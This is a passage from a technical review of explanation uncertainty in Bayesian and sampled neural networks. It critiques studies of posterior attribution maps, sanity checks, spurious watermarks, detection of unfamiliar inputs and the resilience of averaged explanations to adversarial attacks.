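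With a distribution, the researcher has to choose which map sets the order and which output to measure, both of which are clear with one network. Bykov and colleagues call the extension to distributions "non-trivial" and leave it to future work.

The difficulty is easiest to see when a network's output is the sum of its feature scores. Suppose every network gives feature A a score of 1, while one network in ten gives feature B a score of 20 and the others give it 0. Removing A lowers the average output by 1, and removing B lowers it by 2, so maps that rank B first do better in a deletion test on the average output. The mean map ranks B first, with a score of 2 against 1 for A. The intersection map ranks A first and would do worse, although it correctly shows that all the networks use A and most don't use B. A fairer test of the intersection map would remove each feature and count the networks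 whose output falls, which is all of them for A and a tenth of them for B.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose running insertion and deletion twice, ordering features first by the mean map and then by the standard deviation map. They compute the curves for batches of images of the same class, which gives a score per class rather than per image. With the mean map, this is a sensible test of the average prediction, but the result for the standard deviation map is harder to interpret, because a poor one would not mean that the standard deviations were wrong. A feature with the same high score in every network has a standard deviation of zero, so the test removes it last, although removing it would lower the class score a lot.

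Schiller and colleagues instead measure how much the variance of the prediction falls when they replace the features whose sampled scores vary most. This test also fails for the either-or posterior, where setting x₁ to 0 raises the predictive variance from zero to ¼. A variance map would therefore do badly on the test even if it gave the variance of the scores exactly.

Removing features can also push an input outside the training distribution and create new uncertainty. On handwritten digits, rankings of the methods for different images had a correlation of only 0.26, compared with 0.85 for data on wine quality. Even on the wine data, a nearly random order of features scored only slightly worse than a repeatable one. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the sampled Shapley explanations with new random seeds, the order of the features had a rank correlation of 0.005 between runs. This method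 had a deletion score of 1.22, where lower is better. The gradient-based methods scored about 1.12, and their feature rankings had a correlation of about 0.97 between runs.

### Sanity checks for the spread

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted the two randomisation tests to explanation distributions. They expect the standard deviation of the scores to grow as they randomise more layers, starting with the layer closest to the input, and to be larger for networks trained with shuffled labels than with real labels.

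On California house prices, with a small network, the results were:

| Method for sampling networks | Guided Backpropagation: weights | Guided Backpropagation: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| MC dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| MC DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |

DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout is a form of variational inference. The deep ensemble is the only method that passed every test. The abstract overstates this result by including integrated gradients, because the summary of results contains no test of them with the deep ensemble. The conclusion also describes dropout as always passing, but dropout failed two of the four tests on house prices.

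Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye used a weaker criterion for images. They tested MC dropout on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured how similar the standard deviation maps were before and after randomisation, on a scale where 1 means identical. They count a fall in similarity as a pass, but a map can change without showing more uncertainty. With integrated gradients, the standard deviation map became almost blank as the weights became more random, the opposite of the increase they had predicted. After training on shuffled labels, the same method's standard deviation map still had a similarity of 0.89 to the original, which also counts as a pass.

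The expected increase may not occur, because randomising weights can shrink the gradients, and smaller scores have a smaller standard deviation even if the networks disagree completely. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also hold that explanation uncertainty should measure correctness, but the spread of a posterior doesn't necessarily do so, since all the networks that fit the data can make the same mistake. A check closer to the definition would be to add training examples that rule out some of the networks, as one suitable example does for the either-or posterior, and test whether the spread narrows.

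DropConnect did badly here, but it beat dropout on most of Schiller and colleagues' measures. The two papers evaluate maps by different properties, and Schiller and colleagues favored maps that are repeatable and agree with a linear approximation. They also applied DropConnect only to the last layer, but dropout to all the linear layers. Limiting the variation to one layer may have made DropConnect's maps more repeatable.

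### Do people make better decisions with them?

Bykov and colleagues expect their maps to speed up diagnosis and reduce the risk of overlooking cancer, but they did not test the maps with pathologists. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of uncertain explanation.

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied uncertainty from imprecise measurements. The model is fixed, but an input such as the alcohol content of a wine might be off by a percentage point, so its attribution has a range. One version of the explanation plotted that range on each feature's bar. Another used a penalty to reduce the attributions of uncertain features and move some of the credit to other features. In the wine example, the penalty cut alcohol's attribution from +2.5 to +1.3.

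Showing the range helped people understand the system and increased their trust, but they took longer and did not make better decisions. Reducing the uncertain attributions improved trust, confidence and the quality of decisions. An intersection map is somewhat similar because it lowers the relevance of features with variable scores. But it doesn't move the lost credit to other features, and it reflects uncertainty about the weights, so it may not have the same benefits.

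*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a study of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. People relied on the system more when explanations gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but explanations with a single value had no statistically significant effect. The increase from ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants. Greater reliance is an improvement only when the system is right, so a useful trial of posterior maps would give pathologists either a single map or the intersection and union maps, include slides that the network misclassifies, and count how often each group catches the error.

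## What do these distributions reveal that a single map hides?

Sampled maps can show whether different networks that fit the data produce similar maps, which a single map can't. The conclusions they support depend on where the sampled networks come from.

### Equal predictions, different evidence

For a "Flicker+Sag" signal, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi found three networks, sampled with the Laplace approximation, that predict the right class but attribute it to the flicker, the sag or both. Flicker is a repeated fluctuation in the size of the voltage waves, and a sag is a temporary drop. The three networks also have similar predictive entropy, so someone with only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other maps exist. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement, because 100 sampled networks had an average accuracy of 98.16%, against 98.20% for the trained network.

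It is harder to say what the three networks do differently. "Flicker", "Sag" and "Flicker+Sag" are separate classes, so a network that reliably tells them apart must use both disturbances. A map that highlights only one may be a side effect of occlusion, which here sets one of the signal's ten cycles to zero at a time. This can remove a large part of a short sag, but only about a tenth of the flicker. A network can therefore rely on the flicker even if its class probability falls only slightly whichever cycle is removed. The maps show that the networks respond differently to a missing cycle, but not that one of them ignores the sag.

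Chen, Yu and Muttaqi don't report how common such disagreement is, but on clean signals they found the widest spread for flicker and its combinations. They also grouped 500 maps of one oscillatory transient, a short burst of rapid oscillation, into five clusters. All the networks classified the transient correctly, yet the relevance moved gradually away from the disturbance across the clusters. This suggests a continuum more than five distinct strategies.

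These networks all lie close to one trained solution, but separately trained models can disagree too. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found that when many models solve a task about equally well, their explanations can be inconsistent or even contradictory. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) measures the disagreement by the angle between two models' explanations. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the either-or posterior are 90 degrees apart, and so are (6, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 4).

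*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models with low error had different SHAP explanations, some of which ranked the features differently. The researchers knew the true Shapley values, so at most one of the conflicting rankings could be right about the process behind the data, though each could still be right about its own model.

Even an exact posterior over the weights would miss some of this disagreement, because it covers only one architecture. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares tree-based models with linear ones and finds that models with identical predictions give importance to different features in more than a third of cases. In one example, XGBoost (a combination of many decision trees) and logistic regression both rate the same defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions (38%) for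 XGBoost and age (42%) for logistic regression. The pattern held across data sets and random seeds, and with both SHAP and LIME.

On the other hand, a set of equally accurate models can exaggerate the uncertainty in the posterior. Two networks look equally good if their average log-likelihoods per example differ by only 0.001. Over 10,000 training examples, the total difference is 10, which gives one network about 22,000 times the posterior density of the other if their priors are equal. Disagreement between equally accurate models therefore shows that the choice of model affects the explanation, but not that the data support all the explanations equally.

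Where sampled networks agree, their agreement can improve on a single map. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared the trained network's occlusion map with the 5th percentile of 100 sampled maps. For the classes with the clearest differences, the results were:

| Disturbance | Mass accuracy: single map | Mass accuracy: 5th percentile | IoU: single map | IoU: 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.701 |
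| Swell | 0.449 | 0.609 | 0.692 | 0.698 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.639 | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.709 |
| Interruption | 0.340 | 0.324 | 0.378 | 0.341 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.263 | 0.185 |

The low percentile concentrates relevance on sags, swells and oscillatory transients, but it doesn't reliably improve the ranking of the time points, which IoU measures. Over all 15 classes, mass accuracy rises from 0.671 to 0.691 and IoU falls from 0.718 to 0.710. Interruptions do slightly worse on both scores, probably because of the attribution method. Occlusion replaces part of the signal with zeros, and an interruption is already close to zero, so there is little relevance in the true region that the networks could share.

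With every summary, a deep ensemble of five networks did worse than the single map. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that the ensemble's members rely on different parts of the signal, while the Laplace samples share the trained network's main evidence and differ in incidental details that a low percentile removes. A simpler possibility is that the baseline network, which differs from the ensemble's members only in its random seed, was an unusually good one. Its mass accuracy was 0.671. The ensemble's mean map scored 0.625, which is roughly the average over its members if the researchers took absolute values before averaging.

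In 2020, Bykov and colleagues reported a related gain from low percentiles, using LRP and MC dropout. They replaced the most relevant pixels of 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs with random values and recorded how fast the class score fell. For roughly the first 12% of pixels, the score fell faster when they ranked pixels by the 5th or 25th percentile of relevance than when they used standard LRP. Ranking by the median made little difference. On the digits, the low percentiles were worse at finding moderately relevant pixels. A single map therefore seems to place near the top some pixels that would rank lower under other dropout masks.

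### A watermark that survives sampling

Sampled networks can also rely on the same spurious cues. Bykov and colleagues computed intersection maps for photographs with two known examples: the photographer's tag on horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, and the Chinese-language watermarks that often accompany the classes "carton" and "monitor" in ImageNet. These cues appear prominently in the 5th percentile maps for all three classes, so at least 95% of the sampled networks treat them as positive evidence.

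A single map would probably have shown the watermarks too. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag with ordinary attribution maps, and earlier work had already found the ImageNet watermarks. But a user might dismiss a red patch in the corner of a single map as noise, and the intersection map adds evidence that the relevance isn't specific to one setting of the weights. The 5th percentile is positive for the watermarks, whereas it was negative for the lamppost beside the castle.

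What this stability shows depends on how Bykov and colleagues drew the samples, which they don't report for this experiment. For ImageNet they used the standard pretrained VGG16, as in their other ImageNet examples, where they sampled with MC dropout. If they did the same here, every sample shared the convolutional layers that detect the watermark. For PASCAL VOC they trained one VGG16 from scratch. With only one trained network per data set, the experiment can't show whether another training run would learn the same shortcut.

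Some networks may not learn to use the tag as a shortcut. The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested on the horse pictures barely used it, although another classifier for the same task depended on it heavily. To have 95% confidence that at least 95% of training runs learn the shortcut, one would need 59 separately trained networks that all rely on it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Sampling a hundred dropout masks on one network doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed.

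Bykov and colleagues also argue that their maps help distinguish systematic behaviour from artefacts of the explanation technique. This is true of artefacts that change from sample to sample, but if an attribution method tends to highlight sharp lettering whatever the network does with it, the lettering will stay in the 5th percentile map. Covering the watermark would be a better test. If the horse score falls in at least 95 of 100 sampled networks, the reliance on the watermark is real and stable across those samples. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere would show how much of the fall comes from damaging the picture.

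An intersection map that contains a watermark doesn't show how the networks combine it with legitimate evidence. Some might use mostly the watermark and others mostly the horse. Bykov and colleagues suggest that in pathology, real and spurious evidence might appear as separate clusters, which could stop a user from overlooking the real evidence. This would work if different networks rely mainly on different cues, but clustering can't separate the cues if every network uses both in similar proportions.

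### Noise and unfamiliar signals

Networks that agree on the training data may respond differently to other kinds of data, so a wide spread of maps could be a sign that an input is unlike the training data. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested this by adding noise to 7,500 signals and giving them to a classifier trained only on noise-free signals. In some conditions they also added background harmonics, which are regular distortions of the voltage wave.

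| Condition | Accuracy | Width of the 5–95% band | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.983 | 0.117 | 0.046 |
| Noise at 30 dB | 0.503 | 0.138 | 0.048 |
| Noise at 30 dB, with harmonics | 0.460 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.046 |
| Noise at 20 dB, with harmonics | 0.279 | 0.129 | 0.044 |
| Noise at 10 dB | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Noise at 10 dB, with harmonics | 0.128 | 0.158 | 0.055 |

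The band is wider in every noisy condition than on clean signals, but between 30 dB and 20 dB it narrows slightly even though accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. The standard deviation is an even poorer warning of noise. It is 0.046 both on clean signals and at 20 dB, and adding harmonics to moderate noise lowers it below that value. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's summary that dispersion increases under noise is fair only for the strongest noise or for the width of the band. The figures are averages over thousands of signals, so they don't show that anyone could recognise one noisy signal by its band. The comparison also leaves out predictive entropy, so it doesn't show whether the maps give any warning that the predictions don't.

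In the same test, at 10 dB, the 5th percentile map had a mass accuracy of 0.91 for correctly classified signals and 0.55 for misclassified ones. This difference could come from the mix of classes rather than from a link between good predictions and good explanations. If the signals that the network still classifies correctly are mostly flicker and harmonics, for which any map scores close to 1, their average would be high however the network distributed the relevance.

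Chen, Yu and Muttaqi then tested two networks, trained on synthetic data with different seeds, on two chosen recordings of real sags from the University of Cadiz. Both networks classified both recordings correctly and placed most of the relevance on the sag. The widest of the four bands (0.053) belonged to the least confident prediction, which had a probability of 0.638, while the other three predictions had probabilities above 0.95. The widest band would fall on the least confident prediction by chance one time in four. All four bands are also much narrower than the average of 0.117 for clean synthetic signals, so they do not indicate that the recordings are unfamiliar to the networks.

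A larger test included 104 windows cut from the field recordings without manual selection, and synthetic signals with a basic frequency of 47 or 52 Hz instead of 50 Hz. The AUC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar signal has a higher value than a random signal from a familiar set of 150:

| Measure | 47 Hz | 52 Hz | Field recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.730 | 0.795 | 0.614 |
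| Epistemic part of the entropy | 0.649 | 0.695 | 0.550 |
| Width of the explanation band | 0.536 | 0.483 | 0.734 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.524 | 0.459 | 0.708 |

The field recordings are the best evidence that explanation spread provides information beyond predictive uncertainty. The classifier stayed confident on many of them, but the average band widened from 0.111 to 0.200. For the wrong frequencies, the pattern reversed, and band width was no better than chance.

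Occlusion may explain why the two can differ. If every network gives the intact signal a class probability close to 1, nearly all the variation in the occlusion scores comes from the damaged copies, in which a window is set to zero. The band then measures how much the networks disagree about these copies, which can be a lot even when they agree about the intact signal. The predictive variance on the 73 damaged copies might therefore give much the same warning without a map. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi don't compare this variance with the band.

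The mix of classes is a possible confounder here as well. The field recordings contain extra distortions that make them resemble combined disturbances, and some combined disturbances have wide bands even in clean synthetic data. Comparing field recordings with synthetic signals that receive the same predicted class would show how much of the widening comes from unfamiliarity. The sample may also contain as few as 26 separate recordings, because each supplied up to four windows. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi accept that a working detector would need calibrated thresholds, error estimates for the AUCs and more field data. It would also be slow, since computing 100 sampled maps of one signal took 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for one map.

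### Explanations as scientific evidence

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model's explanation, so it matters whether another good model would give a different one. *But Are You Sure?*, a 2023 paper on uncertainty in explanations, warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process they all approximate.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) trained a four-layer Bayesian network on eight input features to predict which dynamical regime governs each part of the ocean. They fitted a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights by variational inference, drew ordinary networks from that distribution, and computed LRP and SHAP maps for each. If a data point's relevance has the same sign in every sampled network, they become more confident about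 its role.

Climate science particularly needs such a check, because a network trained on past data has to predict a changed ocean. Clare and colleagues give the example of wind stress over the Southern Ocean, which will change and could create dynamical connections that are absent from the training data. The either-or posterior illustrates the problem on a very small scale, because its networks' predictions diverge once x₁ and x₂ stop varying together. The sampled maps can reveal in advance that the predictions might diverge.

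Clare and colleagues chose LRP because it works through the network's parameters, and SHAP because it measures how the output responds to changes in the inputs. They describe LRP as capturing model uncertainty and SHAP as capturing the prediction's sensitivity to that uncertainty, but the division is less clear than this suggests because both distributions come from networks sampled from the same posterior. A clearer difference is that the mean SHAP map explains the mean output if SHAP handles missing features the same way for every network, while the theorem about averages doesn't cover their LRP maps, which use LRP-ε in a network of tanh units.

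They checked the maps against physical theory and propose that differences between explanations can indicate where new theory-guided studies are needed. That is a sensible use of disagreement. Agreement with theory is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the sampled networks may rely on the same correlation in the training data, which happens to match what an oceanographer expects.

### Explanations under attack

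A single network's map can also change drastically when someone tampers slightly with the input. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, investigated whether averaged LRP maps are more stable. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to mislead a network. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks they used, changes every pixel by the same amount δ in the direction that raises the loss L:

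x̃ = x + δ · sign(E_W[∇ₓL(x; W)])

For an ordinary network, there is no average over W. Carbone and colleagues measured a map's stability as the share of its most relevant pixels that remain among the most relevant after the attack. If the top 20% contains 200 pixels and 150 of them are still in the top 20% after the attack, the score is 0.75.

The experiments used attacks on 500 test images from each data set, with the Bayesian networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational inference. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, the Bayesian explanations were considerably more stable than those of ordinary networks, including ones trained to resist attacks. This also held for attacks aimed directly at the explanation maps. The ordinary networks' maps often changed a great deal even when the predicted probabilities hardly moved, whereas in the Bayesian networks stable predictions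 tended to come with stable explanations.

Their explanation is that training data usually occupy a small part of the input space. The data determine how the output changes within that part, but not its slope in other directions. In the two-feature example with a Gaussian posterior, all the training inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Every network has weights (½ + t, ½ − t), so all have the same slope along the line. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1 + δ, 1 − δ) takes it off the line and changes the output by 2tδ. A network with a large t is therefore vulnerable, and its map includes relevance that the data never supported. The distribution of t is symmetric around zero, so the average change is zero and the mean map is (½, ½).

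Carbone and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient pointing away from the data averages to zero, assuming an infinitely wide network, infinite data, complete convergence and an uninformative prior. The prior matters even in the small example. If it favours x₁, so that the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the mean map is (0.7, 0.3) and part of the unsupported slope remains. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and variational inference, the improvement was modest. Carbone and colleagues think that the theorem's conditions probably fail there, and that accurate Bayesian networks are too hard to train for large-scale use.

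The attack may also have been weaker against the Bayesian networks. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the average gradient, so it changes each pixel by the full δ even when that average is almost zero and its sign nearly arbitrary. The attack on the Bayesian networks may therefore have been closer to random noise of the same size than to the carefully aimed change used on the ordinary networks. A useful further test would be to apply an attack designed for one network to all of them, or to search for an attack without using gradients.

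Later work hasn't settled whether averaging makes explanations stable. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* reports that ensembles can reduce inconsistency between models, but describes the problem as open. The noise tests on the voltage ensemble can't settle the question either, because they included no single network for comparison.

### Is the spread in the networks or in the method?

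These observations could still be due to the attribution method. If it magnifies small differences between networks, then networks that reason in nearly the same way can have very different maps. The voltage study contains signs of this. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi find higher variance at the start and end of sags and swells, where the occluded window covers both disturbed and normal voltage, and advise readers to consider the window when interpreting the maps there. Shortening the window from one cycle to a quarter of a cycle lowered the IoU of the 25th percentile map from 0.716 to 0.632. By comparison, switching from the single map to the 25th percentile map changed the IoU by less than 0.001.

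Their faithfulness test gives another reason for caution. It compares the relevance of each window with the fall in probability when that window alone is missing. An occlusion map consists of these falls, so the rank correlation should be close to 1, but for the single network it was only 0.22. The likely reasons are that each point averages up to eight overlapping windows, and that taking absolute values turns a rise in probability into positive relevance. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampled version of SHAP, had correlations of 0.05 and 0.03. Too few samples may partly explain KernelSHAP's result, since it ran on only 128 of the roughly one trillion subsets of its 40 blocks of time points.

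This kind of random variation is the easiest to deal with, because one can measure it directly with repeated runs on the same network and sometimes remove it altogether. Clare and colleagues had only eight features, so they computed exact SHAP values from all 256 subsets. If missing features are treated the same way throughout, any difference between two networks' SHAP maps then comes from the networks.

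For methods without randomness, it helps to compare two of them on the same sampled networks, one network at a time, because two methods can have the same average spread for unrelated reasons. For example, a feature's LRP scores in 100 networks can be correlated with its SHAP scores in the same networks. If the scores are unrelated, the correlation will usually lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. A strong correlation means that both methods respond to the same difference between the networks. Scores from gradient times input and occlusion would correlate strongly in the either-or posterior but not in the network with the uncertain bias, where most of the spread is in the gradient times input scores.

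This works only if the two methods differ in kind, which rules out pairing gradient times input with LRP-0 in a ReLU network. Occlusion and SHAP can also share a weakness, because both depend on what replaces a missing feature. If zeros replace it, neither method can easily detect an interruption. Replacing each cycle with normal voltage instead would change the interrupted cycles a lot and the normal ones hardly at all. This wouldn't be a useful test of localisation, because the replacement itself picks out the disturbed region. But if the networks' scores still varied widely inside the interruption, the use of zeros could no longer be the reason.
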